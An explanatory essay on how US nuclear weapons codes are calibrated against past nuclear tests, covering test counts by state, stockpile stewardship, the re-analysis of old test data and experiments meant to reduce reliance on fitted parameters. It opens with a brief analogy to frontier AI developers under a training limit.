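# Past nuclear tests as the basis of weapons simulation, and whether AI developers hold a similar advantage

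## Weapons codes, nuclear tests and the end of testing

A weapons code is a computer program that simulates how a nuclear weapon works, from the detonation of its chemical explosive to the release of its nuclear yield (the total energy of the explosion). Weapons scientists have relied on calculation since the Manhattan Project, but for most of that time they could also check a calculation by exploding the device. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and then stopped. To judge whether ageing warheads still work, its laboratories now run codes, do experiments that fall short of a nuclear explosion, and inspect weapons from the stockpile. These codes contain numbers that earlier scientists fitted to the results of the old tests.

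Some people argue that because weapons codes need data from real explosions, replacing explosions with simulation favours the states that exploded the most devices before they stopped. They add that AI developers may be in a similar position. Under a training limit (a rule or agreement that caps or pauses large AI training runs), the frontier developers, which are the companies already training models at or near the highest capability of the day, would keep their models and data, while their rivals would lose the means of catching up.

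These claims are separate. A state could depend heavily on old tests to run its codes and still gain little over its rivals, if they all want only to keep old designs working and a few dozen tests are enough for that. Some arms control specialists do support the nuclear half of the reasoning. An analysis from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, argues that the United States has a lasting advantage because it has more testing experience than any other country. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), likewise attributes the American ability to do without tests to data from 1,030 past ones. Both pieces oppose new American tests, and the prospect of losing a lead helps their case, so they may overstate the advantage.

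### The stages of a weapon

The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of the computers the US weapons programme will need, describes a nuclear weapon as an energy amplifier. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.6 million joules, while a kilogram of plutonium would release about 88 trillion if all of it underwent fission, roughly 20 million times as much.

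The amplification happens in stages. A chemical explosive compresses a core of fissile material, usually plutonium, until a runaway fission chain reaction occurs in it. This is the first stage, or primary. Most modern designs use boosting, in which a small amount of fusion inside the first stage supplies extra neutrons that raise the fission yield. The first stage gives off an enormous quantity of x-rays. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016) explain in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* that a surrounding case traps this radiation, and the trapped energy sets off the second stage, or secondary, which draws on fusion.

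Each step in the explosion depends on the one before it, so early errors grow. If the explosive pushes a little unevenly, it compresses the core less well, the core releases less fission energy, and the first stage passes less energy to the second. According to the National Academies, small early disturbances can produce large changes in yield because the nuclear reactions multiply the energy so enormously. A simulation code that gets the first moments slightly wrong can therefore get the yield very wrong.

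Even the chemical explosive, the most familiar part of the weapon and the one with the largest open literature, is hard to calculate accurately enough. The simplest theory of detonation treats the burning front as infinitely thin. For gases, it is often right to within 1 or 2 percent, but later experiments found that some quantities, such as pressure, were off by 10 to 15 percent. That error is acceptable in mining but not in weapon design, because the timing of everything afterwards depends on the detonation. Weapons use solid explosives, which are harder to model than gases because they consist of small crystals in a plastic binder and are opaque, so instruments have trouble recording what happens inside them.

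Weapons simulations must also cover a wide range of scales. Chemical reactions take place between molecules, while fission and fusion happen much faster and in the nucleus, which is more than 10,000 times smaller. A complete simulation would have to follow both at once, in three dimensions, through an implosion that is prone to instabilities. The National Academies judge that no calculation can currently resolve every relevant length and time, although established theory covers all the physical processes involved.

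### Calibration and validation

Nobody can compute the whole explosion from first principles, so weapons codes rely on approximations. These approximations contain numbers that developers cannot derive from the physics alone, called adjustable parameters or, informally, "knobs". Adjusting them until the code's output matches experimental measurements is called calibration.

Validation uses the same kind of data, but the scientist compares the code's output with measurements to judge how well the code represents reality, without adjusting any parameters. Suppose a code gives a yield of 80 units for a test that produced 100, and its developers raise one parameter until the code gives 100. That match is not evidence that the code is good, because they adjusted the code to produce it. Running the adjusted code on a second test, one not used in the adjustment, would show them more. Even a close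 result there may not hold for other designs, because two wrong parameters can cancel each other in a group of similar designs and stop cancelling when the design changes.

Weapons scientists can no longer add to the stock of full nuclear tests, and once they have used a test to set a parameter, that test is no longer independent evidence about that parameter.

The early codes depended heavily on calibration. Computers were slow, so designers treated the weapon as if it varied only with distance from the centre, or as if it were perfectly symmetrical about an axis. According to the National Academies, such calculations were not predictive, and designers had to fit them to underground tests in ways that depended on the design. Once fitted, a code could show the effect of a small change, but it could not be trusted for a design that differed much from anything already exploded. A code's tested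 range is the set of designs and conditions close enough to past tests for the calibrated code to be trusted.

A weapon can move outside the range covered by past tests without being redesigned, because factories stop producing some of the original materials, manufacturing methods change, and plutonium ages. The National Academies say that calibrated methods may not be valid after changes in a weapon's manufacturing, age or design. Their study was assessing how much more computing power the weapons programme needs, and weaknesses in older codes support a high estimate. The study describes the tools that designed the current stockpile as still relying heavily on calibration with underground tests.

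### Who tested, and how often

A state's test archive is its measurements, designs and records from past nuclear explosions. Governments keep most of it secret, so outsiders usually count tests instead. The counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025. The last column gives each state's position on the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

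| State | Tests | First test | Last test | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | July 1945 | September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 | Ratified 2000, withdrew ratification 2023 |
| France | 210 | February 1960 | January 1996 | Ratified 1998 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 | Ratified 1998 |
| China | 45 | October 1964 | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
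| North Korea | 6 | October 2006 | September 2017 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | May 1974 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Total | 2,056 | | | |

The United States conducted half of all the tests, and it and the Soviet Union together conducted about 85 percent. The count includes no Israeli tests, although the Arms Control Association reports strong evidence that a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 was an Israeli test carried out with South African help. No government has officially confirmed this.

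Published American totals differ mainly because Britain fired its underground tests in Nevada. The figure of 1,030 comes from an Energy Department list of December 1994, which counts 24 explosions in Nevada as British. Later editions of the list include them in the American total, which makes 1,054. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) divides the 1,054 into 1,026 American tests and 28 joint ones. The joint tests are the 24 explosions in Nevada and four surface shots from 1963 that the older list counted as American. Adding 1,054 to Britain's 45 therefore counts 24 explosions twice. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* and a table from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation give a total of 1,032. This may include the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the Energy Department leaves out because they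 were not tests.

China's total depends on how one counts failures and simultaneous explosions. *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008) gives a list of 46 entries, based on what Chinese weapons scientists told a visiting intelligence officer from Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory. One entry is a 1979 bomb whose parachute failed to open and which produced no nuclear yield, and two are devices that China set off simultaneously on 8 June 1996. Counting that pair as one test brings the total to 45, which matches the Arms Control Association's figure and that of Zhang (2022) in *China*. Reed's list and the Association's count agree in every other year. *China's Nuclear Tests* counts 47, with one more entry than Reed's list somewhere between 1991 and 1996. Some lists include a failed shot of November 1992 that Reed's omits, which would account for the difference.

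None of this changes the order of the states, though the counting rules do skew the comparison slightly. The American list counts two devices that went off together in September 1982 as two tests, while the Arms Control Association counts Pakistan's five simultaneous explosions of 28 May 1998 as one. More important, a count of tests gives little indication of what each test measured. The American total includes 27 tests from a programme to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions, and others meant to show what a blast does to military equipment. Britain had more testing experience to draw on than its total of 45 suggests, since more than half of those explosions took place with American partners at an American site.

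### How testing stopped

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had paused testing once before, from late 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed with an exceptionally large series and the United States followed within weeks. Data continued to accumulate under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which drove most tests underground, and under a 1974 US-Soviet agreement that limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT).

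The major nuclear powers stopped testing after the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union conducted its last test on 24 October 1990 and began a moratorium in 1991, which Russia kept. The last American test, named Divider, took place on 23 September 1992, some 1,400 feet below the Nevada desert. A few days later, a nine-month moratorium took effect under a law that President George H. W. Bush had signed, and President Clinton extended it in July 1993 and again in 1994. France resumed testing in 1995 and finished in January 1996. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September.

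The treaty prohibits any nuclear explosion, however small. It has never entered into force, because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Sources disagree about what the treaty requires of a state that has only signed it. The Energy Department's list describes it as not legally binding on the United States. CISAC holds that a signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's central purpose, and that the United States therefore could not lawfully test without first withdrawing. In practice, the moratoria have restrained testing, rather than the treaty. The most recent nuclear explosion announced by any state was North Korea's in September 2017, although US officials said in February 2026 that China had secretly carried out a small one in 2020.

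When Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993, he also asked for another way to maintain confidence in American weapons. A small group from the three weapons laboratories and the Energy Department drew up stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains US warheads through simulation, non-nuclear experiments and inspection. Reis, who chaired the group as an assistant secretary of energy, and his co-authors describe a change from confidence based on explosive tests to "science-based validated simulation". Each laboratory would get a major new facility. Subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction, would continue in Nevada, partly so that staff kept the skills to resume testing if a president ordered it. The planners also wanted computers 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993 within ten years, and by 2016 the laboratories had exceeded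 that target about 200-fold. The programme would cost 4 to 5 billion dollars a year for ten years, about as much as testing had.

Many in Washington doubted that it would work. In October 1999 the Senate declined to approve the test ban treaty, after three former senior officials, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, had written that nobody had yet made the scientific case for maintaining the stockpile indefinitely without tests. Reis and colleagues concede that the scepticism was arguably justified at the time, but argue that the laboratories have since answered it. Reis founded the programme, so he is judging his own work. The law provides a more regular check by requiring the directors of the three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command to assess the weapons every year and to consider whether a test would help resolve any problem. By CISAC's account these assessments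 have found no technical reason to test, though the assessments themselves are classified.

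## The case that the codes depend on past tests

The weapons laboratories and their outside reviewers argue that the codes depend on past tests, and their case starts with the first bomb. *Weapons Radiochemistry* (Hanson and Oldham, 2021) reports that during the Manhattan Project, a growing number of Los Alamos scientists wanted a full test because it was so hard to calculate how a plutonium implosion weapon would perform. Forecasts for that test, Trinity, ranged from less than one kiloton to 45, and *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) adds that some scientists wondered whether the device would work at all.

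Later codes did far better, partly because designers fitted them to the results of the tests that followed. The argument that the codes depend on past tests is that designers had to do this fitting, and that the fitted codes are reliable only under conditions similar to those tested.

### What the codes cannot compute

The government classifies most of the detail about weapons codes, so the National Academies use the chemical explosive to show why a full calculation is out of reach. A detonation is a shock wave with a thin zone of burning material behind it. A weapon's first stage is roughly 10,000 times larger than the thickness of that zone. A simulation divides space into cells and cannot represent anything smaller than one cell. Even with only one cell across the burning zone, it would need 10,000 cells in each of three directions, or a trillion in total. The laboratories gave the National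 Academies a similar estimate of, in general, billions to trillions of cells for the explosive alone.

Smaller cells also require shorter time steps, so halving the width of every cell gives eight times as many cells, each updated twice as often, and multiplies the work by about sixteen. Programmers can reduce the computation by using small cells only around the moving front, but today's supercomputers are poorly suited to such irregular calculations.

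The chemistry adds to the computing required. Models of the burning typically involve hundreds of chemical species and thousands of possible reactions, many of which take about a trillionth of a second. Few experiments can measure the reaction rates at these pressures, so scientists usually estimate them with separate simulations of molecules, which are also difficult.

In 2001 M. R. Baer published an early simulation of about one cubic millimetre of solid explosive, representing the individual crystals and the plastic between them. It took about a billion cells on one of the leading computers of the time. Baer still had to leave out an accurate treatment of how the crystals deform, rub together and heat up around small voids, and he used a crude model of the burning. To study how a detonation travels round a curve, he would have needed samples centimetres across, and a cube one centimetre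 wide has a thousand times the volume of the piece he simulated.

Computers have improved a great deal since 2001, but the National Academies concluded in 2023 that predictive simulation of high explosives was not feasible even on exascale machines, which perform a billion billion operations per second. Engineers instead fit simplified models to experiments and to detailed simulations of small pieces, and put those models into the code for the whole weapon.

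The later stages present similar problems. Solid plutonium takes six different crystal structures between room temperature and its melting point, and the rate of fission depends sensitively on how the metal responds to compression. Scientists know about that response mostly from experiments, because calculating it means approximating the behaviour of 94 interacting electrons in each atom. The imploding material can also become turbulent, with swirls far too small to simulate directly, so modellers use approximations that they often have to calibrate against experiments and past underground tests. The code must also track the direction and energy of neutrons at every point in space, which is a problem in six dimensions, plus time.

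Computing power is only part of the difficulty. The National Academies say that established theory covers all the relevant processes, but that scientists still do not fully understand some phenomena central to modern weapons. Both can be true. Physicists have had the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century, for example, but still cannot predict a turbulent flow in detail. A faster computer helps when the equations take too long to solve, but when scientists are unsure which approximation to use, they need a measurement. For some conditions inside a weapon, the only direct measurements come from nuclear tests.

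### What the instruments recorded

Test crews measured much more than whether a device went off. Mortensen, Scott and Colgate describe the procedure in *How Archival Test Data Contribute to Certification* (2003). All three worked at Los Alamos, and Mortensen had helped to design and certify three weapons in the American stockpile.

Before a nuclear test, designers fired the chemical explosive around a substitute for the fissile material to check that the implosion had the right shape and timing. They have done hundreds to thousands of these non-nuclear experiments and still do them. If the results were good enough, the laboratory could propose a nuclear test, but the budget allowed far too few tests to answer all the designers' questions. A team of designers, engineers and physicists then worked out which measurements would answer the questions chosen for the test and whether the instruments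 would fit.

For an underground test, the crew lowered the device and a rack of instruments into a hole typically a few thousand feet deep. The rack could weigh 300,000 pounds and took about 6,000 hours of work to build. Long pipes gave each detector a clear view of the device, and shielding between the pipes kept stray radiation from one experiment from spoiling another. The explosion destroyed the underground equipment, so cables had to carry the signals out first, to recording trailers parked far enough away not to fall into the crater. In one type of experiment, television cameras usually sent a single frame before the shock reached them.

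Mortensen and colleagues single out these measurements as the ones that designers now use most when they compare a simulation with an old test:

| Measurement | What the crew recorded | What designers learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction history | Gamma rays over time | How fast the chain reaction grew, and the interval between the first and second stages |
| Neutron timing | Neutrons reaching a distant detector | The neutrons' energies, since faster ones arrive sooner |
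| Neutron images | A picture formed by neutrons passing through a pinhole | The shape of the region that produced them |
| Fusion neutrons | Neutrons from fusion, over time | The temperature where fusion took place |
| Radiochemistry | Isotopes in debris that crews drilled out afterwards | The number of fissions, and the neutron exposure at chosen points |
| Ground shock | The shock that the explosion sent through the earth | The total yield |

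Los Alamos considered reaction history so important that crews recorded it on every nuclear test from Trinity onwards. Ground shock and radiochemistry, two of the other methods, are separate ways to determine the yield, so each can be used to check the other. If they disagree, at least one measurement or its interpretation is wrong.

A set of measurements from a test also constrains a code better than the yield alone. If a code contains two uncertain numbers and the designers know only the total yield of one test, many pairs of values will reproduce that yield, including pairs in which both are wrong. A record of how fast the reaction grew rules out many of those pairs, and an image of where the neutrons came from rules out more.

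### From the measurements to a trusted code

To assess a weapon, designers first choose a suite of past tests that covers the data relevant to it. They simulate each test and compare the results with measurements, such as when the first neutrons appeared, how quickly the reaction multiplied, when boosting began and how large the yield was. They then have to find the cause of any differences.

Sometimes the cause is a mistake in the description of the test or in the program. Often it is one of the program's approximate models, and the designers then change that model's adjustable parameters. *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), a National Research Council review by outside scientists, explains that these models stand in for processes that weapons scientists either did not fully understand or lacked the computing power to calculate. Changing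 a parameter to improve the match for one test may worsen it for another, so the designers look for settings that work reasonably well across the suite.

Calculations seldom reproduce the test data perfectly, and Mortensen and colleagues admit that designers then make "subjective judgments" about whether a calculation is good enough. Each test yields so many measurements, each open to interpretation, that the number of possible combinations is enormous. When the designers are satisfied, they present their account of how the weapon works to a group of peers, who look for wrong assumptions. The process generally takes years, and the laboratory's director relies on its outcome when signing the weapon's certificate.

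Peer review offers some protection against a designer who has tuned a code until it gives the desired answer. But reviewers today depend on the same old tests as the designers and cannot order a new one to settle a disagreement.

Newer codes still go through this comparison. While the laboratories were developing new codes for the era without tests, Mortensen and colleagues expected designers to accept the new codes only if they matched both the old test measurements and current experiments. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that runs the laboratories, planned to continue this work in its fiscal 2011 budget request, *Advanced Simulation and Computing Campaign*. It would catalogue the most important adjustable parameters in its weapons simulations and add more Nevada tests to the suite it used for judging simulations of the first stage.

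### A worked example

The following arithmetic example does not involve weapons physics. Suppose a quantity *y* depends on *x* according to the law *y* = 2*x* + 0.1*x*². The scientists do not know this law, but they have measured *y* exactly in three tests, at *x* = 4, 5 and 6. They assume that *y* is a constant times *x*, and that constant is their one adjustable parameter.

The tests gave 9.6, 12.5 and 15.6. Dividing each by its *x* gives 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, which average 2.5. The calibrated rule is therefore *y* = 2.5*x*.

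| *x* | True value | Calibrated rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (tested) | 9.6 | 10.0 | 4% too high |
| 5 (tested) | 12.5 | 12.5 | none |
| 5.5 | 14.03 | 13.75 | 2% too low |
| 6 (tested) | 15.6 | 15.0 | 4% too low |
| 7 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 7% too low |
| 12 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 22% too low |

The rule is wrong because it leaves out the squared term, but the error is small between the tests. If the scientists ran a fourth test at 5.5 to validate the rule, it would pass with an error of 2 percent, and they might reasonably conclude that they understood the system. Their prediction at 12 would still be off by 22 percent. The rule gives 12.5 for *x* = 5 and 30 for *x* = 12, and nothing in its output shows that predictions are less reliable far from the tests.

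More computing power would not help, because the calculation is already exact and the rule is wrong. A careful scientist might spot a clue in the three tests, where the rule's predictions are too high at one end and too low at the other. But those errors are only 4 percent, and if the measurements were uncertain by 10 percent, the pattern would probably be invisible.

Ageing corresponds to a slow drift in *x*. A warhead certified at *x* = 5.5 might be at 7 after some decades without being redesigned.

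### What the reviewers conclude

The laboratories' sponsors and reviewers describe real codes in much the same way. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the older baseline models relied on "interpolation within the underground data or minimal extrapolation". Interpolation means estimating between known points, as with the rule at 5.5, and extrapolation means estimating beyond them. The agency says designers carefully calibrated the codes to match measurements from the Nevada tests, and could be confident in a calculation as long as it stayed close to what they had tested.

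The agency wrote this to support a request for 616 million dollars, partly for codes with fewer adjustable parameters, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of the older ones. But the National Academies reached the same conclusion in 2023, finding that the design tools still rely heavily on calibration and do not predict outside the range of the data used to calibrate them. They add that tests and other experiments explored some small regions of the possible conditions, and that the boundaries beyond which the various models fail are "not well understood".

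In the worked example, the scientists would at least know that 12 is far from 4, 5 and 6. A weapon has many properties that can change at once, and it may not be obvious which of them matter or how much change is too much.

The National Research Council's 2013 review states that designers were able to use calibrated codes to predict the performance of devices not used in the calibration. This need not contradict the 2023 finding, because those devices could still fall within the range of the ones used. Mortensen and colleagues likewise say that knowledge from a series of similar tests can support the certification of an untested device, provided it is near the tested ones. None of these sources gives an unclassified measure of "near". The 2013 reviewers also share the National Academies' doubts about aged or refurbished weapons.

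Calibrated codes therefore do more than repeat old tests, but they predict only within a region that past tests alone have established. The size of that region is not public. It is also unclear how many tests a state needs. Mortensen and colleagues attribute the laboratories' confidence to more than a thousand tests, but they also say that designers certify a particular weapon against a chosen suite of tests. They do not say how large a suite is. If it is a few dozen tests, most of the thousand would bear only indirectly on any one warhead.

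### What else the archive holds

The laboratories kept more than measurements. In 2019, Los Alamos National Laboratory opened a centre for its classified library, which holds tens of millions of items, from notebooks to films, and whose staff includes research librarians and data engineers. Researchers use the collections every day, according to the laboratory (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). More than 800 of the tests behind the data took place underground, according to reviewers at the National Academies. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the DOE National Security Labs' Use of Archival Nuclear Test* (2009), the laboratories use the test data to establish baselines for the codes, inform the annual assessment of the stockpile, and investigate defects that inspectors find in warheads.

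Old records can also replace new experiments. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a planned set of experiments that workers at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado, had already done years before. Most people at Los Alamos did not know this, but some former Rocky Flats employees working there remembered. Staff found 29 useful documents within 20 minutes, and the laboratory put the $2.5 million meant for a test to another use.

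The documents alone would not have saved that money, since someone had to know that they existed. Much of the skill in weapons work is tacit, learned by practice and seldom written down. A designer who has predicted a yield and then seen the measurement has a sense of how wrong a plausible calculation can be. A designer who was 30 at the last American test is now 64, and the National Nuclear Security Administration was already worried about the shortage of designers with test experience in its budget request for 2011. It reasoned that as those people leave, their successors will have to rely more on the codes, which makes it more important to check the codes thoroughly.

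The laboratories began collecting this knowledge soon after testing stopped. A Los Alamos weapons manager told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that without the effort the country would struggle to restart weapons production. Anti-nuclear groups accepted the archive as necessary for winning military support for a test ban, although some wanted the government to destroy it eventually. Both sides evidently thought the records gave their holder a real capability.

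### Re-analysis of old tests

An archive of past tests can still change, because scientists can measure old samples and films again. Trinity is the clearest published case. The government announced its yield as 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and raised the official figure to 21 in 1963.

Radiochemists work out such a yield from the debris by comparing the number of plutonium atoms that fissioned, *F*, with the number left over, *P*. The share of the plutonium that fissioned is *F* ÷ (*F* + *P*). Multiplying this by the mass of plutonium and by the energy that each kilogram releases gives the plutonium's part of the yield. The method works only if *F* and *P* are in the same proportion in the sample as in the debris as a whole. This is hard to ensure because different elements condense out of a fireball at different times. In 1945 the result varied by about 20 percent from sample to sample. The most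 useful fission products decayed within days or months, so later scientists could not simply repeat the measurement. The 1963 revision drew on two 1946 tests in the Pacific, conducted under quite different conditions.

Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, found a way round this. Some of the vanished fission products had been radioactive zirconium, which decays into stable molybdenum. The decay shifted the isotope ratios of the natural molybdenum in trinitite, the glass left on the desert floor, by a few hundredths of a percent, which modern instruments can detect. The Los Alamos team obtained a yield of 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2, from thirteen samples. This is 18 percent above the official figure, though their error range just overlaps with the one they assign to the old value. They used modern simulation tools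 to interpret the measurements, so the new figure also depends partly on codes.

A second re-analysis shows how much the yield estimate depends on the method. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, bought four pieces of trinitite from a mineral dealer and measured the plutonium and radioactive caesium in them. They obtained 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons, which they attribute to the plutonium core alone, excluding the surrounding uranium, which also fissioned. An earlier study had put the core's share at 14.5 kilotons, just outside their range. They assumed that caesium and plutonium ended up in the glass in equal proportions, but concede that this makes their result too low because caesium is much more volatile. Selby and colleagues had criticised caesium-based yield estimates for a similar reason, so the Los Alamos figure is more trustworthy.

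The Berkeley paper is more useful for its review of two studies from the 1990s that had also used caesium. Those studies assumed that the trinitite covered an area about eleven times as large as later estimates. They also used a figure for the share of fissions producing caesium that Norman and colleagues consider about nine times too high for material that solidified so quickly. The first assumption raised the calculated yield and the second lowered it, so correcting both leaves the old results almost unchanged. Errors in a calibrated code can cancel in the same way and go unnoticed.

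Livermore has done the same kind of work on a larger scale with films. American crews recorded the country's 210 atmospheric tests on about 10,000 films. The organic material in the films lasts at most a century, and Murray (2017) reports in *Summary of the Atmospheric Test Data (Film Scanning and Re-Analysis) Project* that some had already decayed beyond recovery. Copying them onto new film alters the images unpredictably, so the laboratory cleans and scans the originals. Murray describes the ultimate goal as information good enough to validate codes for weapon performance and effects.

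Analysts can calculate a test's yield from the films because the fireball's shock wave grows faster when the explosion releases more energy. The calculated yield varies with the fifth power of the radius at a given moment, so an error of 1 percent in the radius becomes 5 percent in the yield, and an error of 4 percent becomes 22 percent. In the 1950s workers projected the films onto a grid and read off the radius by eye. Gregory Spriggs, the physicist leading the project, said in a story carried by New Hampshire Public Radio that his team was finding some of the old answers wrong by 20 or even 30 percent.

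*Yield Analysis of Nuclear Fireballs* (Delmastro and Spriggs, 2018), a progress report with preliminary results, covers 72 tests and estimates the error of the new yields at about 2.5 percent. The new values tend to be higher than those of 1963 for the smaller explosions and similar on average for the larger ones, with considerable scatter. The calculated yield is proportional to a constant that specialists have disputed for decades. Revisions in 1963 and 1999 lowered the constant by about 10 percent in all, and the Livermore team then raised it by 5 percent to make the film yields agree, on average, with yields from radiochemistry. The films can therefore show that one test was larger than another, but they cannot reveal an error shared by all the radiochemical yields.

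Errors of this size would affect calibration. If the scientists in the worked example had recorded a result 20 percent too high at *x* = 6, their rule would have become *y* = 2.67*x*, and its error at 5.5 would have grown from 2 percent to 5 percent. They could not have noticed without measuring again. Selby told Hutterer that modern physics calculations still use the old radiochemical numbers, and that the new method can significantly improve them.

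These published corrections concern the oldest tests, whose devices least resemble today's warheads. Data from underground tests are also being recovered. A conference poster, *on digitization and recovery of historical U.S. nuclear test seismic data* (2025), reports that Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, has released 1,297 ground-motion recordings of 20 underground tests from 1966 to 1972, taken from old magnetic tapes. But most of the underground measurements that designers use to calibrate codes remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much re-analysis has changed them.

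## The case that better physics is reducing that dependence

The weapons laboratories agree that their older codes are reliable only near past tests, but they argue that better physics has begun to reduce this dependence. In a ten-year plan for its simulation programme, the National Nuclear Security Administration (2004) called extrapolation with the old codes "certainly perilous" and proposed replacing their fitted formulas with models drawn from physical theory. The new codes would still have to reproduce the Nevada results, but designers could also use them for weapons that no longer matched the tested designs.

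The agency pointed out that designers had extrapolated even when they could test, because limits on the size of explosions kept them from testing every weapon under the conditions of its intended use. But they had controlled the materials and shape of each device they fired. Warheads now change with age in ways nobody controls, so the laboratories have to extrapolate further.

### What replaces a knob

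The worked example with *x* and *y* shows what such a replacement involves. The scientists did not know the true law, *y* = 2*x* + 0.1*x*². They had fitted the rule *y* = 2.5*x* to tests at *x* = 4, 5 and 6, and at *x* = 12 it was 22 percent too low.

Suppose they now know from theory that two effects produce *y*, one proportional to *x* and the other to *x*². They measure the strength of each effect in the laboratory, without a full test. They correctly measure the first as 2, but they measure the second as 0.11, which is 10 percent too high. Their new rule gives 39.8 at *x* = 12, where the true value is 38.4, so the error has fallen from 22 percent to about 4 percent.

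The scientists did not use the three tests to set either number, so all three are independent checks. The new rule gives 9.76, 12.75 and 15.96, and the tests gave 9.6, 12.5 and 15.6. Agreement to within about 2 percent is evidence for the rule. But if the scientists then lower the 0.11 until the match is perfect, that number is once again fitted to the tests.

The laboratories follow the same plan on a far larger scale. Ernest Moniz, then Secretary of Energy, described the steps in Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015). The laboratories divide the explosion into its main processes, measure each one in experiments, check a simulation of it against the measurements, and combine the simulations into a model of the whole. Even in the programme's own account, the final check is to compare that model with the database of past nuclear tests.

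In practice, designers use the archive for more than that. The 2004 plan called it "absolutely essential" that they keep fitting a code to each weapon's old tests for short-term work, while the laboratories developed the physics that would make fitting less necessary.

The National Research Council's 2013 review of the laboratories' science gives a further reason for the effort. The old data come from weapons that were new when tested and differed subtly from those now in the stockpile. A parameter fitted to those data may carry the differences into every later calculation.

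### Experiments in place of explosions

Physical models need measurements, and the laboratories get them from several kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | What scientists do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray images of implosions, mainly at Los Alamos | Implode a full-size core made of a substitute metal and photograph it with X-rays | Plutonium, and any nuclear reaction |
| Subcritical experiments in Nevada | Drive small amounts of real plutonium with chemical explosive | The nuclear explosion, and often the full size |
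| High-energy lasers, chiefly at Livermore | Heat and compress small samples to extreme temperatures and pressures | The size and shape of a weapon |

Reis and colleagues say that modern instruments analyse implosions far more precisely than was possible during the testing era. The laser experiments have also measured quantities that were previously hard to measure. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026) reports that a multi-year campaign has developed a way to measure the temperature of plutonium under extreme pressure. Two models of a metal can predict the same density at a given pressure but different temperatures, so measuring the temperature can rule one of them out.

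Laser experiments also test the codes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) explains that its fusion codes can simulate instrument readings, so scientists can compare a prediction directly with what the detectors recorded. The facility carries out hundreds of experiments a year, mostly for stockpile stewardship. The ability to make these comparisons does not show how well the codes predicted fusion ignition.

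Research on ageing plutonium produced knowledge that the old tests could not have supplied, because the oldest plutonium was only about fifty years old when testing stopped. Helium builds up in plutonium as it decays, and many specialists expected the helium bubbles to merge into voids that would weaken the metal. Scientists studied old plutonium from the stockpile and samples they had made to age faster by adding an isotope that decays more quickly. According to Reis and colleagues, the voids have not appeared, and other properties change smoothly with age. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last at least 85 years.

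Reis and colleagues acknowledge that in 2016 scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when a chemical explosive drives it as it would in a weapon.

JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, found more serious gaps in the experiments. Its *Hydrodynamic and Nuclear Experiments* (2011), which the government released with classified passages removed, examined plans to implode scaled-down weapon cores of real plutonium. JASON judged these experiments useful for checking whether the laboratories could predict a whole implosion. But it found that the planned instruments would not be accurate enough to distinguish between competing models of plutonium, or to measure the features of the implosion that matter most for boosting.

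JASON advised doing simpler experiments first, to measure the properties of plutonium one at a time. There were too few of these, and the laboratories were several years behind a plan they had drawn up in 2007. The panel considered the programme's scientific base strong, but criticised the laboratories for putting too little effort into the measurements that would allow a physical model to replace a fitted one.

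### The energy balance problem

Goodwin (2021) writes in *Nuclear Weapons Technology 101 for Policy Wonks* that experiments without nuclear explosions have resolved "energy balance", which broadly means accounting for where the energy in an exploding weapon goes. He adds that an understanding of boosting is "close at hand". Goodwin designed nuclear weapons for twenty years and then led Livermore's weapons programme from 2001 to 2013.

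Published sources give few details, but they describe the solution of a problem that may be the same one. In 2009 the Energy Department gave one of its main scientific awards to Omar Hurricane, a Livermore physicist who worked on the design of second stages. The citation, in DOE Office of Science's *Omar Hurricane, 2009*, credits him with advancing the understanding of a "longstanding nuclear weapons physics anomaly". Neither the department nor the laboratory names the anomaly, so it is only a reasonable guess that it was the energy balance problem.

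Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Omar Hurricane wins E.O. Lawrence Award* reports that the search for a physical explanation of the anomaly had failed for years. George Miller, the laboratory's director, had worked on the anomaly as a designer nearly thirty years earlier. Hurricane's team identified the processes responsible, built computer models that could make predictions about them, and then ran experiments to check the predictions. Goodwin, who still headed the weapons programme, said the resulting model could simulate warheads across a wide range of conditions in the stockpile.

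The programme promised this kind of progress, and new tests might not have produced it, since designers had known of the anomaly throughout the last years of testing without resolving it. But the public evidence comes from the award itself and from people who ran the programme. Nobody outside the programme can check how far beyond the old tests the model holds.

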